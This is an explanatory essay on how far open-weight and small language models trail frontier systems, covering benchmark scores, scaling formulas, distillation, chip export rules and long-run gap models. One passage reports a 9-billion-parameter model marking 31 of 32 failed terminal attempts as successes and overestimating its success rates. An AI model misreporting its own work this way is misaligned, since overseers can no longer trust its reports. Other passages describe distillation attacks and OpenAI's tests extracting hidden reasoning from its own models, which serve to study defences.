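In August, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that Qwen3.8 27B had scored 52 on the index, one point behind GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). GLM-5.2 had been level with GPT-5.4 in June. If the two were still level in August, Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on a gaming graphics card, was five to six months behind the closed frontier. The best open-weight model of any size at the time was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 60 according to *Qwen3.8-Max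 Lands With A Bang*.

Revisions of the index have changed these scores considerably. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 in May, according to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). By August its score was 38, as a reader noted in the discussion thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*. Qwen3.8 27B has since fallen from 52 to 20 with version 5 of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists a median of 11 for comparable models.

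So the lag has stayed within or close to Epoch AI's range of 6 to 12 months, and the newest model may have shortened it. Tests with private questions would probably show a longer lag, as *How far behind are open models?* found for open-weight models in general.

Artificial Analysis tests the full-precision model on a data-centre server, and Hugging Face estimates that the four-bit copy on a home machine loses one to three index points. Qwen3.8 27B also reaches its score by writing at great length. It takes 28.8 minutes per task on the current index at 64 tokens a second, or roughly 110,000 tokens. Epoch AI reserved memory for only 8,000 tokens, although an agent may not need to keep all 110,000 in memory at once.

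### What extra size still buys

On the May index, size bought almost nothing. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 47, one point more than Qwen3.6 27B. A large study of open-weight models found that this depends on the subject. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used scores from about 7,000 models, counting the many variants that people make from one base model. For each size and date they estimated a ceiling, the score that only 2% of models exceed. In simplified form, their formula is

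ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b ln(N) + f(t)

Here q is the ceiling, N is the number of parameters, f(t) is a trend over time and b measures how much size helps.

For models with 13 billion parameters, the latest ceiling is about 94% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of school competition problems, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, up from 3% and 15% in the earliest data. The late value of b is 0.76 for mathematics and 0.47 for MMLU-Pro. If the logarithm is natural, doubling a model's size multiplies its odds of a right answer by 2^b, or about 1.7 for mathematics and 1.4 for MMLU-Pro. Going from 13 to 26 billion parameters would then raise the ceiling from 94% to 96% in mathematics and from 52% to 60% on MMLU-Pro.

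Size therefore helps at least as much in mathematics when the gain is measured in odds, but a 13-billion-parameter model already answers nearly every question on that test correctly, which leaves larger models almost no room to score higher. The 94% is evidence that small models can do hard school mathematics, but not that they equal large ones at mathematics in general.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low MMLU-Pro ceiling to the knowledge the test requires, which a model has to store in its parameters. Epoch AI's data support this explanation. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, one percentage point above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 52% on MMLU-Pro, where Claude scored 77%.

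Small here refers only to the number of parameters. When Zhang and colleagues sorted models by training compute instead, the best mathematics scores had risen mainly among heavily trained models, with little sign of improvement among those trained with the least compute. So the best small models probably take a lot of compute to train.

### Reasoning without written steps

The 52% ceiling is well below the 77% that Qwen3 14B scores on the same exam in Epoch AI's data. The most likely explanation is a difference in how the questions were asked. Zhang and colleagues followed the procedure of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. On multiple-choice exams, this procedure compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed answers, so the model can't work anything out in writing, as it can on the mathematics problems. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen3 14B reasoned at length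 before it answered.

A model that must answer immediately makes only one pass through its layers. Each token it writes before answering gives it another pass and a place to store intermediate results. A larger model does more in each pass, so size should matter most when the model can't write anything first. On this reading, the MMLU-Pro result suggests that doubling a model's size from 13 billion parameters improves its immediate answers by about eight points. It also means that the gap between 94% and 52% is partly due to a difference in how the models were tested.

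Pairs of related models in Epoch AI's data also suggest that size matters less for models that reason at length. Qwen2.5, a generation that wrote little before answering, scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro with 14 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion. Its programming versions scored 55.6% and 64%. In the next generation, which reasons at length, the same increase in size added under three points, from 77% to 79.8%. Two models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on R1's outputs both scored 74%. Results on GPQA-Diamond fit this pattern less well, since the larger of the two DeepSeek models scored 62% and the smaller 48%.

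Written reasoning thus lets a small model make up for some of its missing size by running longer. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on Artificial Analysis's current index at its highest reasoning setting, 18 at medium, 16 at low and 10 with reasoning switched off. The score of 10 is about the median for its class.

### Jobs at a computer terminal

Small models do much worse as software agents, which have to take dozens of steps in a row, than on exams, even hard ones, where each question needs one answer. In October 2026, Suvarna and colleagues tested two models with 9 billion parameters on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Qwen3.5-9B finished 21.6% of them, and Tmax-9B, the same model with extra training on terminal work, finished 31.5%. GLM-5.2 finished 62.3%, and the best frontier system on the public leaderboard finished 87.4%.

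Suvarna and colleagues then gave each model 32 independent tries at every job and counted a job as solved if any of them worked. Tmax-9B rose to 61.8%, almost exactly what GLM-5.2 scores in one try. On an easier set of 100 jobs, Tmax-9B went from 55.1% to 84.0%, while GLM-5.2 went from 72.8% to 92.0%, so the gap shrank from about 18 points to 8. The small models can therefore do many of the jobs they fail, but not reliably.

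That count assumes that somebody knows which of the 32 tries worked. To test this, the researchers took 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each job and had different models read the logs and choose the best one:

| Who chooses among the 32 attempts | Jobs solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Nobody (a random pick) | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.0% |
| A perfect judge | 56.2% |

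A small model that checks its own work gets less than half of the possible gain. On one job, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 tries but marked 31 of them as successes. Small models also overestimate their chances before they start. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 41 points, Tmax-9B by 24 and GLM-5.2 by 15. This makes it hard to build a cheap system that calls on a large model only when the small one can't do the task, because the small one often doesn't recognise when it can't.

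Repeated attempts also take a lot of computation. Tmax-9B uses all of its 9 billion parameters for each token, while GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion of its 744 billion. If the attempts are equally long, 32 tries by the small model take about seven times as much arithmetic as one try by the large one. The small model can run on a home computer because it needs less memory. Repeated attempts make most sense for work that can be checked automatically, such as code that comes with tests.

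The size of the gap also depends on the program that connects the model to the computer. On the easier set, Qwen3.5-9B scored 43% with one program and 25% with another, while GLM-5.2 ranged from 73% to 84%.

### Can networks of smaller models beat the frontier?

Andrew Trask, the founder of the non-profit OpenMined, thinks combining models can make up for their individual weaknesses. In *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, he claims that networks of smaller models now beat every frontier system on speed, accuracy and cost. His argument rests on an old result in machine learning that combining models' answers cancels some of their errors when they make different mistakes. If three models each get a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time. If they all make the same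 mistakes, voting doesn't improve accuracy.

The main evidence is a test by OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one service. Thomas, in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, gave 100 research tasks to panels of models with web search, and had another model merge their answers into one:

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, merged by Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.0% |
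| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, merged by Opus 4.8 | 68.3% |
| Opus 4.8 twice, merged by Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, merged by Opus 4.8 | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |

No panel that beat Fable 5 contained a small or open-weight model, and the best of them included Fable 5 itself. Trask concedes that the list is mostly closed models and predicts that adding open ones would lower the cost further. The cheap panel came within a point of Fable 5 at half the price, but Opus 4.8 wrote its final answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, like GPT-5.5, is not a home-computer model.

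Merging two runs of Opus 4.8 raised its score by 6.7 points. So a good part of the improvement comes from trying twice and combining the results, which a frontier developer can also do with its own best model. Thomas did not test Fable 5 merged with itself, so the table compares panels with a single run of the leader.

A version of the test from two weeks earlier is better evidence for Trask's view. In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*, Thomas (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to merge the answers of the same cheap panel. The combination scored 63.8%, ahead of every individual model tested, including GPT-5.5 at 60.4%. Fable 5 was not in that test. But the scores were unstable. DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own scored 40.6% in May and 60.3% in June, a change far larger than most of the differences in the table.

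Thomas also says the method is not a drop-in replacement for Fable 5, because the test contains no long tasks, "which is where Fable shines". Anthropic sells the model for work that lasts days. On jobs like that, errors build up from step to step, and combining answers means choosing between whole attempts instead of merging a few paragraphs. Small models were bad at making that choice in the terminal study. Trask's claim holds for panels of strong models on short research questions, but there is no evidence yet that it holds for models that run on one computer.

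### When a laptop might match Claude Fable 5

Most people don't have the expensive gaming card in Epoch AI's study. They have something closer to a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, which by Epoch AI's estimate can hold a model of about 12 billion parameters. Ars Technica's *Google's new Gemma 4 12B model* (2026) reported that Google aimed Gemma 4 12B at such machines.

Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* forecast in June 2026 that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 would run on a 16-gigabyte device by early 2029, a little over two and a half years after Fable 5 came out. The forecast assumes that open-weight models stay about four months behind on benchmarks and that small models keep improving at their recent pace. Pateder calls it conservative because it assumes no improvement in laptops.

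The forecast is about equal scores on benchmarks, chiefly the Artificial Analysis index. Pateder expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months, until the second half of 2029 or early 2030. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the version of the index that Pateder used, so nobody will be able to check the forecast exactly as stated.

Two and a half years looks like a long lag, given past scores. In May 2025 an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had built on Qwen3 scored 42 on the version of the index then in use, one point below o1-mini, which was eight and a half months old. If laptop models kept to that lag, one would match Fable 5 on the index in 2027. One reason to expect a longer lag is that Fable 5's strength is in long jobs, and 9-billion-parameter models still fail most of the jobs on Terminal-Bench.

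The difference between scores and work also matters for forecasts about larger machines. At a 2026 conference, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called the estimate conservative (AI Engineer, 2026). Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, more than a year early. The index score alone does not show whether it can also do GLM-5.2's work at a terminal.

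## Why do smaller models catch up, and what could slow them?

Better chips, better training methods and learning from stronger models all let a developer reach an old frontier level for a fraction of the original cost. But frontier developers use most of the same improvements. An improvement that helps everyone equally makes last year's abilities available on a laptop, but it doesn't narrow the gap between followers and the leader.

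### Fitting a better model into the same machine

Each generation of chips does more arithmetic and holds more data per dollar, so a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to train and run. On home computers, the main limit is memory, and the gain has been modest. Moving from Nvidia's RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 raised the size of the largest model that fits on the card from 28 to 40 billion parameters. By Zhang and colleagues' estimate of how size affects performance, that increase multiplies a model's odds of a right answer on the academic exam MMLU-Pro by about 1.2. Frontier developers also buy new chips, usually earlier and in bulk, so cheaper hardware can't shorten their lead on its own.

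Storing the weights less precisely has done more. Developers usually train a model with about 16 bits per parameter. They can then shrink it by rounding each parameter to one of 16 levels, which takes only four bits. The memory available for weights on an RTX 5090 would hold about 11 billion parameters at 16 bits, but it holds 40 billion at four. By the same estimate, the extra size multiplies the odds by about 1.8, though the rounding slightly reduces accuracy. Further gains from this method will be small, because there are only four bits left to save.

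Many large models, including Kimi K3, also use a mixture of experts, in which a small routing network picks a few blocks of parameters to process each token. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters used per token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time therefore needs about a tenth of the compute of an equally large model that uses them all. According to researchers cited in Mint's *Don’t look now, but China’s AI is catching up fast*, Tencent probably trained such a model with about a tenth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1, and reported comparable results. The design reduces computation but not memory use, so it helps a company short of chips far more than someone with a laptop.

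### What the "secret sauce" study measured

Developers also learn to get more out of the same arithmetic, by designing better networks, choosing better training text and adjusting the procedure. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated what this was worth from 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's training compute and its MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing, and fitted

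ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + 0.79 log₁₀(c) + period + company + model

Here y is the score and c is the training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers shared by a given date. The company term captures what one developer does better than others, its "secret sauce", and the model term is whatever remains.

Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the right-hand side, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2. Shared progress between the first period (early 2023) and the last (late 2024) added 0.69, the same effect as using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute. So a developer in the last period needed about 7.5 times less compute to reach a given score than one in the first.

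The differences between companies are larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. These figures include any gains from training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), so the study can't separate those gains from the companies' own ingenuity. Microsoft's figure is also based on an exam. Its Phi-4 model did well on academic questions but poorly in users' votes, so part of the 60-fold advantage may be skill at exams.

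Mertens and colleagues then looked for the smallest training run that reached a corrected score of 15%. Among the major developers, the compute fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 operations for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, the drop is close to 8,000-fold, but that figure depends on one extreme model out of several hundred, so luck or training aimed at the exam could account for some of it.

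The best models went the other way. Llama 2 70B, the top scorer of the first period, took 10^23.9 operations. GPT-4.5, the top scorer of the last, took about 10^27.6, or 5,000 times as many. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Those are shares of each model's score, and the researchers calculated the sources of the improvement separately. In log-odds, the left-hand side of the formula, the contributions were:

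| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest run above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The company's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |

The two results don't conflict, because shared progress added the same 0.7 in both columns. A developer content with 15% could use that gain, and a similar one from its own methods, to shrink its training run to a fiftieth of the size. Frontier developers instead combined the gain with 5,000 times as much compute. Multiplying 5,000 by the 7.5-fold shared gain gives 37,500 times as much effective compute, and raw compute accounts for about four fifths of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

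The study therefore supports the premise that old capabilities become cheap. It doesn't show that cheap models are approaching the best ones, because the 50-fold fall is for a score of 15%, while GPT-4.5 scored 85%.

OpenAI and other closed developers don't publish their training compute, so the researchers used outside estimates for large closed models. Dropping those models left the main pattern intact. The researchers also left out ten reasoning models, including o1. With those models included, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, shared progress amounted to an 11-fold gain instead of 7.5-fold, which is consistent with the high mathematics scores of small models.

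### How one model learns from another

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match a large "teacher" model's probabilities for every possible next word. Ordinary text shows only which word came next, but the teacher's probabilities also show how plausible the alternatives were, so the student learns more from each word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal these probabilities. Lambert explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that developers who distill a rival's model now train on the text it generates instead.

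CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes how the teacher's outputs enter each stage of training. In simplified form:

1. The developer sends the teacher questions on skills that the student lacks, and collects the answers, along with the reasoning behind them where it can.
2. A capable model, often the teacher again, removes duplicates and errors from the collection.
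3. The developer trains the student to reproduce the good answers. This is supervised fine-tuning.
4. The student attempts hard problems by itself, and training reinforces whatever succeeded. The teacher can grade work that no simple program can check, such as the conversion of a whole codebase into another language.

The gains build on each other. A student model that has learned more from the teacher's answers solves more hard problems, which gives it more successes to learn from. Its outputs can also help train its successor.

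It doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all, to distil R1 into smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI lists the results:

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
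| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's ability on MATH but very little of its science ability as measured by GPQA, where guessing alone scores 25%. Distillation cut the compute needed to reach the same score several-fold on GPQA and a hundred-fold or more on MATH.

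Epoch AI bases its several-fold estimate for a broad range of abilities on weaker evidence. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. Human voters also preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do clearly worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

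Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Lambert estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges together contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, and thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model. Lambert expected DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges to make a negligible difference. Lambert also notes that training on a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, and doubts that distillation is a crucial factor for these companies.

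CNAS infers that distillation does help Chinese firms, because skilled firms in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to put so much effort into it otherwise. But CNAS concedes that nobody has measured the gain, because that would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Test results don't settle the question either. Chinese models do best on science and coding and worst on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would a decision to use scarce compute on skills that customers pay for.

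### Learning to reason

The reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1 depend on the fourth step above, applied to problems with checkable answers.

Other developers copied the idea quickly. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, two months after o1-preview, and Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI fellow, told reporters that DeepSeek's researchers had "figured it out within a few months". DeepSeek's model was less polished. On one word puzzle, it took more than two minutes to answer, while OpenAI's took 10 seconds, according to Mint. According to Epoch AI, some of the followers used several times less training compute than OpenAI. They also avoided the risk that the method wouldn't work, because OpenAI had already shown that it did.

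Distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, because the student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute in this stage. A developer can get a good starting point by distilling a rival's model but still needs its own chips to go further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, likewise says that a distilled model's ability depends on how many outputs its developer obtained and on the compute available to train it.

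### Ten times less compute

Epoch AI asked whether these improvements could make up for the roughly ten-fold gap in compute between the leading companies and developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI. An improvement can do so only if it helps the developers with less compute more than it helps the leading companies.

Epoch AI expects richer AI companies to innovate at least as fast as companies short of chips, although a shortage pushes a company to find ways to use less compute, and DeepSeek has invented influential methods. Most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments, so richer companies can test more ideas. Some inventions also help more in larger training runs. Richer companies can hire more easily too, since junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

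Copying a method takes less time than inventing it, and not only in language models. Within seven months, a small academic team with little public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its version scored 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. But even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three more months to train a model with it, while the rival kept advancing. Leaders also read the followers' papers. MiniMax and Zhipu use more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying were enough.

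That leaves distillation as the only route that clearly favours the follower. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a ten-fold compute gap several-fold but does not close it. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, for instance, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would still need 2.5 times as much as it has.

A gap of that size looks small on an exam. By the formula from the secret sauce study, if the leader scores 80% on MMLU-Pro, a developer with equally good methods but ten times less effective compute would score about 65%. With 2.5 times less effective compute, it would score about 75%.

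Leaderboards show followers getting closer to the leader. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied the ratings of 422 models on LM Arena, which are based on users' votes. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so the narrowing wasn't just a few companies filling the top places with variants.

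They also compared each new model with its developer's previous one in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing. For every additional 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next model improved by an extra 4.8 points. In their mathematical model, this happens when returns to investment diminish, because a developer that is weak in a skill gains more from the next dollar it spends there.

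Raman and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause. Distillation aimed at a model's weak spots would produce the same pattern as the developer's own research on them. Part of the convergence may also have a simpler explanation, since users can't easily tell two good answers apart. On private tests, open models have fallen further behind since early 2025.

### Do followers need a leader?

Four-bit storage and mixture of experts work whether or not anyone is ahead, but distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student at something, and fast imitation needs someone to have shown that a method works.

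The teacher doesn't have to be the best model in the world, or a competitor's. Anthropic says that frontier companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Lambert thinks this is why Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. CNAS points out that a Chinese developer can also learn from another Chinese developer whose model has already absorbed an American model's skills.

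If Epoch AI is right, a developer without a stronger teacher model would need several times as much compute to build the same model. If the factor is four, better methods would make up the difference in a little over a year at the average pace of shared progress in the secret sauce data, or sooner if the developer's budget also grew. This is a rough figure based on a weak guess, but it suggests that losing teacher models would delay these developers without stopping them.

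Anyone who says that spreading small models matters more than leading therefore assumes that somebody else will keep building frontier models and selling access to them. A hospital or a country that only buys AI can accept that. But a government that gives up on the frontier becomes dependent on the leaders, who can restrict access and began doing so in 2026.

### The rule on rented chips

US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could apparently still rent time on the same chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against this, which it said was meant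 to keep companies from using remote computing to get around the existing limits (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in three months, around half of what training DeepSeek-R1 is thought to have taken. That is plenty to train a small model but far too little to train a 2027 flagship.

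Operators that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the bureau will decide case by case. Until then, nobody can say how much capacity Chinese developers will lose.

The effect also depends on the developer. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.) Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT has a peak speed of 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

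### Hiding the reasoning

The leading companies have also made their models harder for other models to learn from, mainly by protecting the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment that shows why this reasoning is valuable. OpenAI trained copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. Some copies saw only the answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer sees. Others also saw the exact reasoning, and they did better, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

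OpenAI then attacked its own models to see whether it could recover hidden reasoning. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has stronger safeguards. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that the data distillers harvest from Claude had fallen by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic had earlier linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation.

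Both companies measured their own defences, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices. Neither figure measures how much weaker the rival models become. Distillers can still collect the visible answers, which were the baseline in OpenAI's experiment. The protection also has a drawback for ordinary customers. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to read the reasoning to see when an agent is going wrong.

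### Reported delays and the nine-month forecast

So far the evidence that these limits are having an effect comes mostly from unnamed sources. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, two people told Reuters. One of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times).

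Another source said Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which hasn't happened. A source also said that Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models as teachers because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to use. Moonshot didn't comment, and in July it said that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

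Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* attributes GLM-5.5's delay to reduced access to chips. The new chip rule can hardly explain a missed November date, since it took effect only on the 19th. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects blocking distillation to hurt first, because it affects the updates between major releases, which depend on post-training. He expects the chip rule to hurt later, in the large training runs for the next flagship models. Z.ai's latest update, GLM-5.4, suggests a way to cope. Z.ai kept the model at 750 billion parameters but changed its design, and says it now matches models three or four times the size.

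The same Tom's Hardware article forecasts that the lag could grow from three to six months to nine if limits on distillation slow Chinese developers further. It doesn't say who made the estimate or how. Simple arithmetic makes nine months plausible. A developer whose models come out three months behind the frontier has an average lag of six months if it releases one every six months, and nine months if it releases one a year. But this calculation ignores other developers' releases and any updates in between, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro less than four months after K3.

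A nine-month lag would be about three times that of the best open-weight models on a broad mix of tests at the start of December. But private tests already showed roughly that lag in the spring, before any of the new limits took effect.

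## Over the long run, does the gap close or stay open?

Chip rules and hidden reasoning may change the lag by some months over the next year or two. Whether the gap eventually closes depends on how much ability each extra unit of compute continues to add. A group at MIT FutureTech argued in 2025 that cheap models would nearly catch up. A year later, the same group showed that the answer depends on the measure, and that on some, including the time horizon, the leaders pull further ahead every year.

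### A fixed budget against a growing one

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson compare a frontier developer, which spends more on training every year, with a developer that spends the same amount each time, say $1,000. ("Meek" is their word for models trained or run on a limited budget.) By the paper's estimates, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so each year a dollar buys both developers about four times as much effective compute. The frontier developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

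They measure ability by loss, the average penalty a model incurs for giving too little probability to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better. Over many training runs of different sizes, researchers have found that loss falls as a power of compute:

L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

C is effective compute, and A is a constant. L₀ is a floor on the loss that no amount of compute removes, because human text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α is about 0.155, so halving the part of the loss above the floor takes roughly 90 times as much compute.

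The floor is the same for both developers, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. If both start with C₀, the gap after t years is

ΔL = A × (s^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (s^t × g^t × C₀)^(−α)

where s is the yearly growth in effective compute that everybody shares and g is the yearly growth in the frontier developer's spending. At the start the two terms are equal. The frontier's term then shrinks faster, so a gap opens. But that term can't fall below zero, and once it is most of the way there, further spending gains little while the fixed-budget developer is still improving. Both terms end up near zero, and so does the difference.

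Suppose, using round numbers close to the paper's, that shared progress is 4x a year, extra frontier spending is 3x a year, the exponent is 0.154, and both developers start with a loss 1 unit above the floor. The gap between them peaks at 0.21 after about three and a half years, when the fixed-budget developer's loss is 0.48 above the floor and the frontier developer's is 0.27. By year 10 the losses are 0.12 and 0.02 above the floor, and the gap has narrowed to 0.10.

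Recent growth rates are fairly close to these. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year and frontier training costs grow 3.5x a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x.

The date of the peak depends only on the growth rates and the exponent:

t = ln(ln(s × g) / ln s) / (α × ln g)

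C₀ doesn't appear in it. A developer that starts with a bigger budget faces a smaller gap, but the gap peaks just as late.

The 2025 paper also considers people who only want to run a model, not train one. The price of running a model of given ability had been falling at least ninefold a year, so a fixed sum would run a model with nine times as many effective parameters each year. Well-trained models need training compute in proportion to the square of their size, so this is like an 81-fold yearly increase in training compute, against 14-fold at the frontier. On these figures, the user catches up fast and ends up running the frontier model itself, but only if somebody else trains the better model and then sells or releases it.

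The evidence in the paper was thin. Among models priced at 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens, the gap to the best model's score on MMLU-Pro had narrowed sharply. When the researchers sorted open models by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. Lynch was more confident in an MIT Sloan article: "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long."

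The paper acknowledged a bigger problem. Loss measures how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text, but models that learn by trial and error may acquire skills that aren't in that text. In a contest, a tiny difference in loss could also decide who wins.

### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), including Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, kept the same two developers and asked which measures of ability, other than loss, would also show the gap closing.

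Over the long run, the gap closes on any bounded measure. Suppose a test has a top score of 100%, more compute never lowers a model's score, and both developers' compute grows without end. Both scores then rise towards the same limit, so the difference between them shrinks to nothing. This holds however fast the leader moves, as long as the follower's effective compute keeps growing.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) had reached a similar conclusion without the theorem. The paper argues that improvements everybody shares leave the leaders' advantage in place unless performance has a ceiling. Its example is reading handwritten digits, which computers have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

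For unbounded measures, Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof needs a technical condition that rules out erratic curves.) The reason is visible in the worked case, where effective compute grows as 4^t for one developer and 12^t for the other:

- Take the natural logarithm once, and the two become 1.39t and 2.48t. The difference grows by 1.10 every year.
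- Take it again, and they become ln t + 0.33 and ln t + 0.91. The difference is 0.58 in every year, however long one waits.

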